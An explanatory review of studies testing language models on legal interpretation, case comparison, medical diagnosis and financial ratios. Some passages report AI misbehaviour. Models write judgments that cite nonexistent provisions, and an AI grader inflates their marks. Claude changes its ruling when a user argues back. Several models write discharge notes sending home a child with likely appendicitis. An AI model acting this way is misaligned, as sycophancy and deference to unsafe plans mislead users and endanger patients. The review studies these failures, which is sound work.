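Judge Newsom reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to gossip columns, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. In the later case, *Deleon*, he gave models a more modest role, as one aid alongside dictionaries. Critics reply that a model asked about a word may draw mainly on writing about its meaning, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions, rather than on how people use it.

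Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models' answers are stable and match what people think. They gave 15 models 138 hypothetical disputes based on real insurance policies, each phrased in nine ways. Some changes were tiny, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". In other phrasings, the model had to say whether the policyholder was *not* covered, agree or disagree with a statement, or choose the right answer from two listed options.

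Fourteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ranged from very small to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 was the only closed model. The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond learning from large amounts of text and learning to follow instructions, because Newsom's argument depends on what models gain from that text. We can infer much less from the results about the products that judges or clients would use today.

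Across the nine phrasings, the answer changed in all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. When asked the plain question, three of the models gave the same answer to every dispute, which suggests that their answers did not depend on the facts.

Those totals understate how consistent the better models were. A model with an independent one-in-ten chance of error on each phrasing would give the same answer to all nine on only 39% of disputes. GPT-4 did so on 5 of the 138, but it gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings on 125. Four phrasings produced two-thirds of the minority answers, and three of those four contained "not" or "disagree". Questions like "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" are hard for people too, as the researchers acknowledge. But negation explains only part of the inconsistency, because even without those four phrasings the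 models were unanimous only a third of the time.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with people using an earlier survey in which 1,338 American English speakers had judged the same disputes, with about 30 answers to each. They tested how well the strength of each model's preference for "covered" predicted the share of people who gave that answer. On the plain question, it accounted for 60% of the variation in that share for GPT-4 and 52% for the largest instruction-trained Llama model. No other model exceeded 27% on any phrasing. GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always saying "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

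One of GPT-4's mistakes looks very much like a response to surface cues. A policy covered "escape of water" from an internal source such as a burst pipe. A sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ran through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people did. A leaking bathtub is a standard example of what such policies cover, but this one leaked paint. The question may have encouraged the error by asking how people would understand "internal source", which drew attention away from the word "water".

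Opinions differ on whether 83% is good enough. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong about one dispute in six defeats its purpose, especially if it gives no reliable sign of its uncertainty. They also describe a study of real cases by Eric Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them. Martínez drew a more favourable conclusion because the judges and lawyers in the study often disagreed with laypeople too. Comparing the model with judges and lawyers seems fairer, since a judge who doesn't consult a model will usually rely on intuition and a dictionary. Intuition can also mislead, as it did the judges who overestimated support for their reading of "earth movement".

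Instability may be easier to fix than poor agreement with human opinion. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers were fairly stable under rephrasing when it reasoned before answering, but still matched human opinion poorly. Stability alone would not help much in a dispute that divides ordinary readers. If 18 out of 30 people think a policy covers the damage, a judge needs to know about the other 12, but would not learn about them from a model that answers "yes" nine times out of nine.

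### Following an argument through several steps

Lawyers also have to work through possibilities when they compare cases. A lawyer faced with an unfavourable precedent looks for a difference that would justify another outcome, and then has to anticipate the reply. Suppose a company once won a trade-secret case partly because its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company suing now has no such agreements. The defendant can point to this distinction. The company can downplay it by citing its locked laboratories, which also show that it protected the secret. If it took no such precautions, the defendant can emphasise the distinction. Since one fact may bear on several legal issues, both moves may be available at once.

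Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned this into a test with fixed rules. They call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. They generated pairs of imaginary cases, each with four facts that favoured one party or the other, and gave the models a chart of how strongly each kind of fact supports each legal issue. A weak link does not count if an opposing fact has a strong link to the same issue. A program worked out the correct answers.

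All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. When asked whether either side could emphasise or downplay a given distinction, the five reasoning models were right 65–92% of the time. That fell to 11–34% when they had to find every significant distinction in a pair. One of the five, Qwen3, also has a version that answers without a long chain of thought. That version scored 30% on the single distinctions, compared with 79% for the reasoning version, and 0% on the full task, compared with 34%.

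Part of the drop on the full task comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for an answer that missed one distinction or added a wrong one. If a pair has four distinctions, as in the paper's worked example, a model that gets each one right 65% of the time will get all four right only 18% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results were close to this, at 65% on single distinctions and 11% on the full task. The scoring doesn't account for GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 analysed single distinctions correctly 92% of the time and so should have managed all four about 72% of the time, but it scored below 34%. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5 had trouble keeping track of the whole analysis as well as with its parts.

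An error by GPT-OSS-120B shows how this can happen. The model judged a distinction significant after concluding that nothing in the precedent supported the same legal issue. Each step in its written reasoning followed from the one before, but it had overlooked another branch of the chart, through which something in the precedent did support that issue.

The paper's title refers to its finding that models wrote more when they were wrong. On single distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or word fragments) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can get stuck in unproductive loops. But harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the difference does not show that longer reasoning does harm. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that it helps a good deal.

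The test is artificial, since the facts are already sorted and nobody has to decide what a word means or whether a witness is credible. But this also leaves the models few familiar phrases to rely on, so the test comes close to measuring structural reasoning alone. The models reasoned much better about one possibility at a time than about all of them together.

### Judgments that looked right

Real legal writing also requires deciding which rules apply. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam includes a multiple-choice test and a practical paper that requires writing a judgment. The researchers connected the models to a search system containing statutes and past rulings, and the official examiners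 marked the results.

On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 20 of 30 questions correctly but scored 40% because it ran out of time. None of them passed the practical paper, which required 50 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three received zero for their use of legal provisions.

The examiners said GPT-4.1's judgment looked legitimate until read carefully. The model confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, so its reasoning addressed a problem that was not in the case. Claude's decision was largely correct, but its reasons contradicted one another and cited some provisions that did not exist. The examiners admitted that the polished writing had impressed them too at first. Karp and colleagues call this deceptive plausibility and worry that it would mislead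 people without legal training.

The form of these judgments misled another model, GPT-4o, which could not tell them from sound ones even when it had the correct legal analysis. The researchers gave it that analysis and the marking criteria, then asked it to mark the same three papers. It awarded 88, 90 and 85 points. It gave each paper 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero. It also put Bielik only three points behind GPT-4.1, while the examiners had put it 29 points behind.

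The exam is weak evidence about models in general. It involved one case, a single attempt by each system, and models that newer ones have long surpassed. The examiners also knew they were marking AI work, because exam secrecy rules prevented a blind comparison, although they maintained that the papers were too far below human standards for this to matter. The search system also contributed to the poor results by relying on surface cues. It looked for texts with similar wording, so it sometimes gave the model provisions from unrelated statutes that used the same vocabulary.

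### How far advocacy sways a model

Courts have long brought out rival readings by letting each side argue for its own. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examined whether models do better when they hear both sides. It used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had been divided in every case, so competent lawyers could defend either outcome. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Some set-ups were the same model with more or less reasoning, and some used models that had also written arguments.

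Such cases have no correct answer, so Suttle and Lillis used win rates to measure how far the judge responded to the advocate rather than the case. They assigned each advocate model to both sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of argument made no difference. On average, the more persuasive advocate won 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. For large commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that range was 66–79%.

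Judges should be open to argument, so a figure above 50% is not a fault in itself. A low figure can even be a bad sign. GPT-5 nano, a small model set to reason as little as possible, seemed the hardest to persuade. But its decisions were apparently close to random, since it changed them in 58% of trials when the researchers only swapped the order of the parties and their arguments.

Swapping the order changed the result in at least 11% of trials for every judge, and Suttle and Lillis treat this as an effect of order that goes beyond ordinary inconsistency. The evidence for this is mixed for the strongest models. They checked consistency by asking for decisions with no arguments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer 92% of the time. A model that consistent would still contradict itself in up to 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so inconsistency alone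 could explain the 11% of decisions that changed after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so about 6% of its decisions would change by chance, but the swap changed 18%.

In another experiment, closer to how people use a chatbot, the judge models first decided a case on the facts alone and then received an argument for the side they had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides in 11% of cases when it saw the argument without its earlier answer, and in 55% when the argument came as a reply to that answer. The argument was for the same side in both conditions, so the extra changes probably came from a tendency to give way to a user who disagrees. GPT-5.1 changed sides slightly less often when the argument came as a reply to its earlier answer.

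An employee who asks about the reimbursement contract and gets the answer $0 might therefore be able to persuade Claude that the answer is $4,000, and a manager might be able to persuade it to change the answer back to $0. Each would have a justification for the reading they wanted. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model's choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it, much as models in *CausalT5k* identified a flaw and then ignored it.

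### Why the models did so well at filling gaps

These results seem at first to conflict with *Generative Gap Filling*, in which models correctly inferred what a hidden clause said 88% of the time, compared with 59% for practising lawyers. That study used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which must account for some of the difference. In a repeat of the test on 119 recent commercial contracts, most of them filed too late for at least two of the models to have seen them in training, accuracy was 87%.

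The kind of task probably affects scores as much as the age of the models does. To predict a hidden clause, a model has to supply what parties to such a deal would normally agree, and Wang and colleagues penalised models for doing nearly the same thing. For example, the assumption that an agreement states its purpose is likely to be right when the task is to predict the missing clause, but it is an error when the question is what the passage guarantees.

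The 119 contracts offer a way to check this explanation. The researchers had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The models were right about 94% of the time when a clause followed the rule and about 60% of the time when it reversed it. The sorting was exploratory and experts might dispute some of it, but results by type of contract show a similar pattern. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which are highly standardised, and 61% for indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate individually.

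The models' 60% score on unusual clauses is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have used the text as well as recall. The best evidence comes from a contract between a musician and a booking agency. The musician cancelled a show after an injury, and the hidden clause said that the agency would keep its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Another part of the contract said that cancelling would not affect the right to commission. The leading models were right more than 90% of the time when they were given the contract, but barely better than chance without it. Only 32% of laypeople given the same text got it right.

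The models did less well on the details. A manufacturer had made extra bottles because a customer forecast that it would need them, and the models usually worked out that the customer had to pay. The researchers then asked at what price. Under the hidden clause, the manufacturer could charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. Of the 84 runs that had got the main question right, none chose this answer and 81 chose the contract price, which appears prominently in the first section. People did much better. The contract price was an understandable guess without the hidden clause, but the text did not justify choosing it so consistently.

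The researchers also rewrote each of the three contracts in their main experiment to favour the other party, but kept the questions the same. The models' accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. They changed many of their answers to suit the new text, but still relied too much on conventional expectations. Lawyers can make the same mistake. They did worse than laypeople on the main question about the bottles because many assumed that only a signed purchase order could oblige the customer to pay, which is common but was not what these parties had agreed.

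Consulting a second model does not always expose an error. All six models got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and each of the five clauses reversed a usual rule. One clause, for example, let a licence holder transfer its rights to anyone without asking the owner. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer, so a user who compared them would have seen no disagreement.

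## Do models weigh alternative diagnoses before they commit?

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could plausibly explain a patient's symptoms, and is the medical counterpart of reading a legal clause in two ways. A doctor draws up the list early, then narrows it with questions and tests. Marc Succi, a doctor who studies language models at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, gave TechTarget the example of heart failure and asthma, which can produce similar symptoms.

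A model can reach the correct diagnosis without properly weighing the alternatives. Suppose a breathless patient has asthma, and a model says so because breathlessness often appears with asthma in its training data. The reasons it gives may all be true, but it would have given the same diagnosis to a breathless patient with heart failure. An examiner who graded only the final diagnosis for the asthma patient would give the model full credit and not discover that it would misdiagnose the other patient.

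Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, describe a case in which the familiar answer was wrong. A football hit a 22-year-old man in the face, and his lips and tongue swelled. Swelling like this often means a severe allergic reaction, which doctors treat with epinephrine. Llama 3.3 70B chose epinephrine. But the man had no rash, his blood pressure was normal, and he had had similar symptoms before. Repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited condition for which fresh frozen plasma, a blood product, works better. The model's explanation mentioned hereditary angioedema, but only in the claim that plasma was not a first-line emergency treatment.

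Doctors use the term premature closure for committing to a diagnosis before the information supports it. A model might do this because it lacks information about the rival condition, because it has that information but fails to infer that the facts point to the condition, or because it tends to answer even when it could detect that the facts are insufficient. These causes are worth trying to distinguish because each needs a different remedy.

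Missing knowledge is probably the weakest explanation. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), four recent models scored 92–99% on MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These scores suggest that the models' gaps in textbook medical knowledge are small, at least in English. On another set of medical questions, the same models scored 98–99% in English but 79–93% in Yoruba, so gaps in knowledge may still matter for patients who write in some other languages.

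### Familiar cues and decisive facts

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them, and six models answered both the original and altered versions of those 68.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
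| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(These figures come from the paper's table. Its running text attaches three of the drops to the wrong models.)

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Models tend to avoid "none" options in any subject, so the drops don't measure how much medical reasoning was missing. All six models are also now old.

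*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning more directly with mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger a habitual response that the facts rule out. One question describes a lethargic patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting. Medical texts often link anticoagulants to bleeding in the brain, but that is impossible in this patient. GPT-4o still gave a brain bleed as a possibility, citing the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, although an abnormal EEG is expected in a patient with no brain. The right answer was to find out more about the patient's history before treating anything.

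Another question involved measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb. The model o1 followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful reading, and claimed that a specialised cuff could take the reading from the forehead, though no such cuff exists.

Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably be expected to answer it, so the errors are mostly failures of inference. GPT-4o surely had enough information about brains and bleeding, but it did not infer what followed from the patient having no brain. Five physicians averaged 66% on the test, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 52%.

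Physicians fell for these cues too. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians chose a wrong answer, and DeepSeek-R1 was right about half the time on those. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice. They wrote the questions to find weaknesses, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model would make this kind of mistake with ordinary patients.

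Newer models do much better. When Merenda and colleagues ran the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% and o3 scored 68%, both above the physicians' average. Both models date from 2025. An updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 56%, close to the earlier version's 52%, which suggests that the two studies' methods were reasonably comparable. The questions have been public for some time, so some models may have seen them in training. Still, the best models can evidently override a familiar cue most of the time. Weaker models remain far behind. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Medmarks* that 61 models, many of them small, averaged 37% on this test.

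More reasoning did not always help. Merenda and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 53% when it answered directly and 34% when prompted to think step by step. With reasoning mode on, it scored 45%. A 72-billion-parameter medical model fell from 56% to 30% under the same step-by-step instruction.

One possible explanation is that about half of the questions offer the option of seeking more information. A model that answers immediately may correctly pick that option by default, while longer reasoning may lead a model to choose a treatment instead. *MedEinst* (2026), a benchmark of paired cases that differ only in the details distinguishing two similar diseases, reports a similar failure in reasoning models. Some models reasoned at length in defence of a wrong first guess, while others missed the key evidence or reasoned too little.

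### How to score a list of possibilities

These tests require a single answer, so they reveal the differential, the list of plausible diagnoses, only indirectly. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) asked for it directly. They presented 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to 21 models in stages. Each model first read the patient's history and selected the plausible diagnoses, then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. It received the next facts even if its differential had been wrong.

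The models often failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnoses, but did best on final diagnoses. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports that failure rates for final diagnosis were below 40% for every model and as low as 9% for the best. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but that seems to be true only of the best ones.

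The 80% figure is also easy to misread, because the questions told models to select all the answers that applied, and Rao and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. If a question lists eight conditions and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and fail 83% of the time.

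The gap is smaller on another measure in the study, which apparently gives credit for partly correct answers. Overall accuracy on this measure ranged from 81% to 90%. After allowing for other factors, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. That is still substantial, but part of the difference must come from timing, because a model has test results for the final question that it lacks at the start.

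Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too soon, whereas clinicians stay uncertain and refine the list of possible diagnoses. The failure rate alone can't support this conclusion, because a model fails if it leaves out heart failure but also if it lists every plausible condition and adds an unlikely one. The second kind of failure is nearly the opposite of settling too soon.

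Rao and colleagues calculate the study's main score, PrIME-LLM, by plotting a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and taking the pentagon's area as a share of the largest possible one. Because area grows with the square of length, a model that was 88% accurate on all five kinds would score about 77% (0.88²). Grok 4's score of 78%, the highest in the study, therefore does not mean that it was wrong 22% of the time.

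Rao and colleagues turned off optional reasoning settings, which many users would have on, and did not give physicians the same test. Models built for reasoning averaged 76% on the pentagon score, compared with 67% for the rest. So the study is good evidence that differential diagnoses were harder for these models than final diagnoses, but weak evidence about how far current models fall short of a doctor.

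Models can do well when a case unfolds in stages. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave three models and two physicians a Chinese qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. On 20 questions that each described a single case, the models scored 60–70%, the senior physician 95% and the less experienced physician 65%. On 47 questions in linked sets, where new facts arrived as the case developed, the models scored 89–96%, the senior physician 94% and the less experienced physician 77%. The researchers emphasize the models' single-case scores as a sign of weak clinical reasoning, but the linked questions also require reasoning, and there were more than twice as many of them.

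### Which facts to ask for

Exam questions and teaching cases supply the relevant facts, while a doctor has to decide what to ask. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) withheld facts until a model requested them. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds, from the first appointment to the full genetic results. In each round, each of 32 models could request one item at a time before committing to a diagnosis, a differential (a list of possible diagnoses) and a treatment plan.

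The models averaged 67% on diagnosis, 59% on treatment and 44% on the differential, where every model scored lowest. The scoring was more generous than the all-or-nothing rule in Rao and colleagues' study, because it gave half marks for partly correct entries and counted only a model's best matches to the reference list. Differentials still scored 23 points below diagnoses, close to the 21-point gap that Rao and colleagues found with partial credit. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the cases and measures differ. Braitsch and colleagues also warn that experts often disagree about what belongs in a differential.

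The models requested less information as a case went on, averaging 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, so they often chose a treatment without seeing the genetic results that should have guided it. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. But stronger models may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so the correlation does not prove that more questions would have corrected the answers.

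Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression. When the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it remained so in the third round 66% of the time, and 51% of diagnoses that were right at first had become wrong or incomplete by then. Much of this happened because the third round required a far more specific diagnosis, which is less worrying than anchoring. In one case, the models correctly began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and correctly changed to acute myeloid leukaemia when new results arrived, but lost marks for not giving the full subtype and risk category. The strongest models rarely stayed wrong, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors.

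In this study, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for clinicians, and 91% of the samples reached the threshold for high quality. Yet accuracy across all the models averaged only 56%. A model can reason well from the facts it has collected and still go wrong because it never requested a test it needed, which makes the gap in its justification hard to notice. The paper's abstract describes reasoning quality as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but its results show a moderate positive correlation of 0.56.

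An experiment in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) helps to distinguish stopping too early from poor inference. Each case has a marked point at which the facts first become sufficient to pick the right diagnosis from ten candidates. The researchers took cases in which a model had stopped before that point and given a wrong diagnosis, then showed the model all the facts up to the marked point, without its earlier answer. Depending on the model, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 49–78% of those cases.

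In about half to three-quarters of these errors, the model could interpret the evidence but gave a diagnosis before receiving it. In the rest, it had enough evidence and still ranked another diagnosis first, which suggests a failure of knowledge or inference. The first share may be slightly too high, because the models did not see their earlier diagnosis and so never had to abandon it, as they would in a real conversation.

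### Declining to answer

If a model commits to an answer too early, telling it to be more careful might help. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested this on five models with four sets of questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. Two sets were multiple-choice, from MedQA and from AfriMed-QA, a benchmark with questions from African medical schools. The researchers deleted the correct option from half of these questions, mixed them with the intact ones, and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate.

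The other two sets came from HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which contain health conversations and marking criteria written by physicians. One was a selection of 861 ordinary questions, and the other was 191 adversarial requests that physicians designed to draw out unsafe advice.

Each model answered once under a baseline prompt and again under a safety prompt. For the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt added that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the conversations, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty instead of speculating when it lacked information. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model answered when it should have held back, under each prompt.

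| Model | MedQA, correct option deleted | AfriMed-QA, correct option deleted | Ordinary health questions | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |

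On the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt cut the average error rate from about 70% to 48%. The prompt contained no medical information, so the errors it removed must have come largely from a tendency to answer rather than abstain. Kim and Jung's mathematics test supports this explanation, because a clearer instruction removed most of Gemini's errors. The remaining errors are harder to classify because a model may have had high confidence in a wrong option, which is a failure of inference or knowledge, or it may have needed an even firmer instruction.

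Caution only slightly reduced most of the models' accuracy on the intact questions, with four of them losing an average of one percentage point. The exception was Grok 3, which had the largest reduction in unjustified answers but also lost more accuracy on questions that it should have answered.

Some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable answers. When Bedi and colleagues altered 100 MedQA questions, the clinician accepted only 68, presumably because another option was defensible in many of the others. Handler and colleagues describe no similar check. If 32% of their altered MedQA questions also had a defensible option, and every model always chose it, the baseline rates on the remaining questions would still be about 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with the reported 55% and 81%.

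The ordinary health questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot. Physicians had judged 181 of them to be low-risk but too vague to answer properly without more context. Under the baseline prompt, the models answered these directly 73–96% of the time. On 180 vague questions about possible emergencies, they gave advice without urging proper care only 5–36% of the time.

Handler and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more signs of danger than signs of missing information, which would make danger easier for a model to respond to. If so, the models' caution may depend on surface cues. The phrase "chest pain" often precedes advice to seek help, but a vague question about tiredness contains no similar cue that the patient has left out a fact.

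But the measure is an imperfect test of whether a model considered alternatives. For vague low-risk questions, an answer counted as premature closure if the model replied directly without asking for clarification. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave little context. Under the baseline prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended a follow-up appointment. Handler and colleagues present this answer as premature closure, and it scored 0.08 on the physicians' criteria. Under the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes only briefly, emphasized seeing a healthcare provider more, and explained when the tremors would need emergency care. That answer scored 0.75.

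The second answer may well be safer, but the first listed more possible diagnoses. The first answer fell short because it gave advice without asking for more information. The 73–96% figure is therefore best read as how often models did not ask for missing context, and some of those answers may have covered the main possibilities quite well.

The baseline prompt probably raised that rate by asking for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", so a model that replied directly was partly following instructions. GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested, scored the answers. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7 (a kappa of 0.685), but that model was also one of the five, and no clinicians scored the answers.

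The safety prompt helped less with conversations than with exam questions, lowering the overall rate by only four to eight percentage points. It did not seem to make the models needlessly cautious. On 250 questions that contained enough context, they asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere about 3.5% of the time under either prompt.

That favourable trade may not hold in every specialty. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a set of psychiatric cases, experts judged that some descriptions contained too little information for a diagnosis. Most of the models diagnosed more than 60% of these anyway, although the instructions allowed them to abstain. The models that made this mistake less often also tended to abstain more when the experts thought there was enough information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* concludes that prompting models to abstain trades one kind of error for another.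 Comparing different models is weaker evidence for this than comparing the same model under two prompts, as Handler and colleagues did. But psychiatric diagnoses may be harder to tell apart than exam answers, in which case a general instruction to be careful would make a model withhold good answers along with bad ones.

### A correct diagnosis with the wrong plan

The most worrying failures were on the adversarial requests, most of which drew unsafe guidance from every model, even under the safety prompt. However, some of these requests pressured the model in ways an ordinary patient would not.

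One request was for notes discharging a five-year-old from the emergency department with oral antibiotics and a follow-up visit the next morning. The child had had three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, with fever, nausea and several physical signs of appendicitis, and needed a surgeon's opinion and admission to hospital. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge under both prompts, and in some answers they named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis but still wrote up the plan to send the child home. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 signalled a risk but also went along with the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

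The models that named appendicitis had reached the right diagnosis, so this is not premature closure in the usual sense. They had the medical knowledge and had made the main inference, but did not act on it. Their answers would have passed an exam graded only on the diagnosis. The request came with a decision already made, and a secretary taking dictation would have typed the notes without comment. But the prompt had told the models to respond as an experienced physician, who would have objected before writing anything.

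## Do models work through financial statements or match familiar formulas?

Financial statements use similar labels for different quantities. Suppose a company reports sales of $60 million for the first six months of the year and $100 million for the first nine. Its third-quarter sales were therefore $40 million. If it sold $50 million in the same quarter a year earlier, sales fell by 20%. A model that mistakes the year-to-date figure of $100 million for the quarterly one will report that sales doubled. The $100 million does appear in the accounts, so looking it up would not expose the mistake.

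A similar mistake comes from mixing a balance, which describes a single date, with a flow, which builds up over a period. Suppose customers owed a company $10 million at the start of the year and $30 million at the end, and the company had sales of $144 million that year. To estimate how long customers take to pay, an analyst might divide the average balance of $20 million by sales and multiply by 360 days, which gives 50 days. A model that uses only the closing balance gets 75 days. Some analysts also use the closing balance, so whether 75 is an error depends on which definition the reader has in mind.

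### Taking away the formula

*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such mistakes with its own benchmark, FinIndices, built from the accounts of 829 listed companies and released in July 2026. The prompts contain full-length statements, about 16,000 tokens on average, with irrelevant periods and the parent company's separate accounts mixed in. Of the 640 test questions, 483 ask for one value and 157 for a table, such as four ratios for each of three periods. Three experts checked the answers, and the researchers kept only questions on which at least two agreed.

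Each model answered the questions with the formula in the prompt and again without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One value, formula given | One value, no formula | Table, formula given | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
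| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.2 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 22.7 |

Gemini fell from 70.70% to 38.22% on table tasks. Tong and colleagues call this a collapse and treat it as evidence that models match surface patterns instead of understanding accounts.

A table with even one wrong value gets no credit, so the score falls by more than the share of correct values does. Suppose a table has eight values, close to the average of 7.75, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. Gemini's two scores would then imply that it got about 96% of values right with the formula and 89% without it (the eighth roots of 0.707 and 0.382).

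Values in a real table are not independent, since one misunderstood formula can spoil a whole row. Gemini's accuracy per value was therefore probably lower than these estimates, though it cannot have been lower than the table scores. The strict score also makes practical sense, because an analyst who receives a table with one wrong figure usually cannot tell which one is wrong.

### Recall, convention and reasoning

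A question that omits the formula tests at least two abilities, knowing what the term means and finding and combining the right figures. The paper is inconsistent about which ability the models lacked. According to its abstract, models memorised the formulas in training but do not understand them, but according to an appendix, the results prove that models never memorised them.

Breaking down the table questions helps to separate the two. In 108 of them, the main difficulty was an accounting definition or matching balances to flows. Gemini completed 69 of these with the formula and only 25 without it. The other 49 also required work across several periods, such as subtracting one year-to-date figure from another, and removing the formula reduced Gemini's total only from 42 to 35. GPT-5.4 similarly fell from 59 to 17 on the first group and from 44 to 32 on the second. (These counts are converted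 from the paper's percentages.) Without the formula, the models mostly kept their ability to work across periods, which takes several steps of reasoning, but lost most of their marks where the answer depended on a definition.

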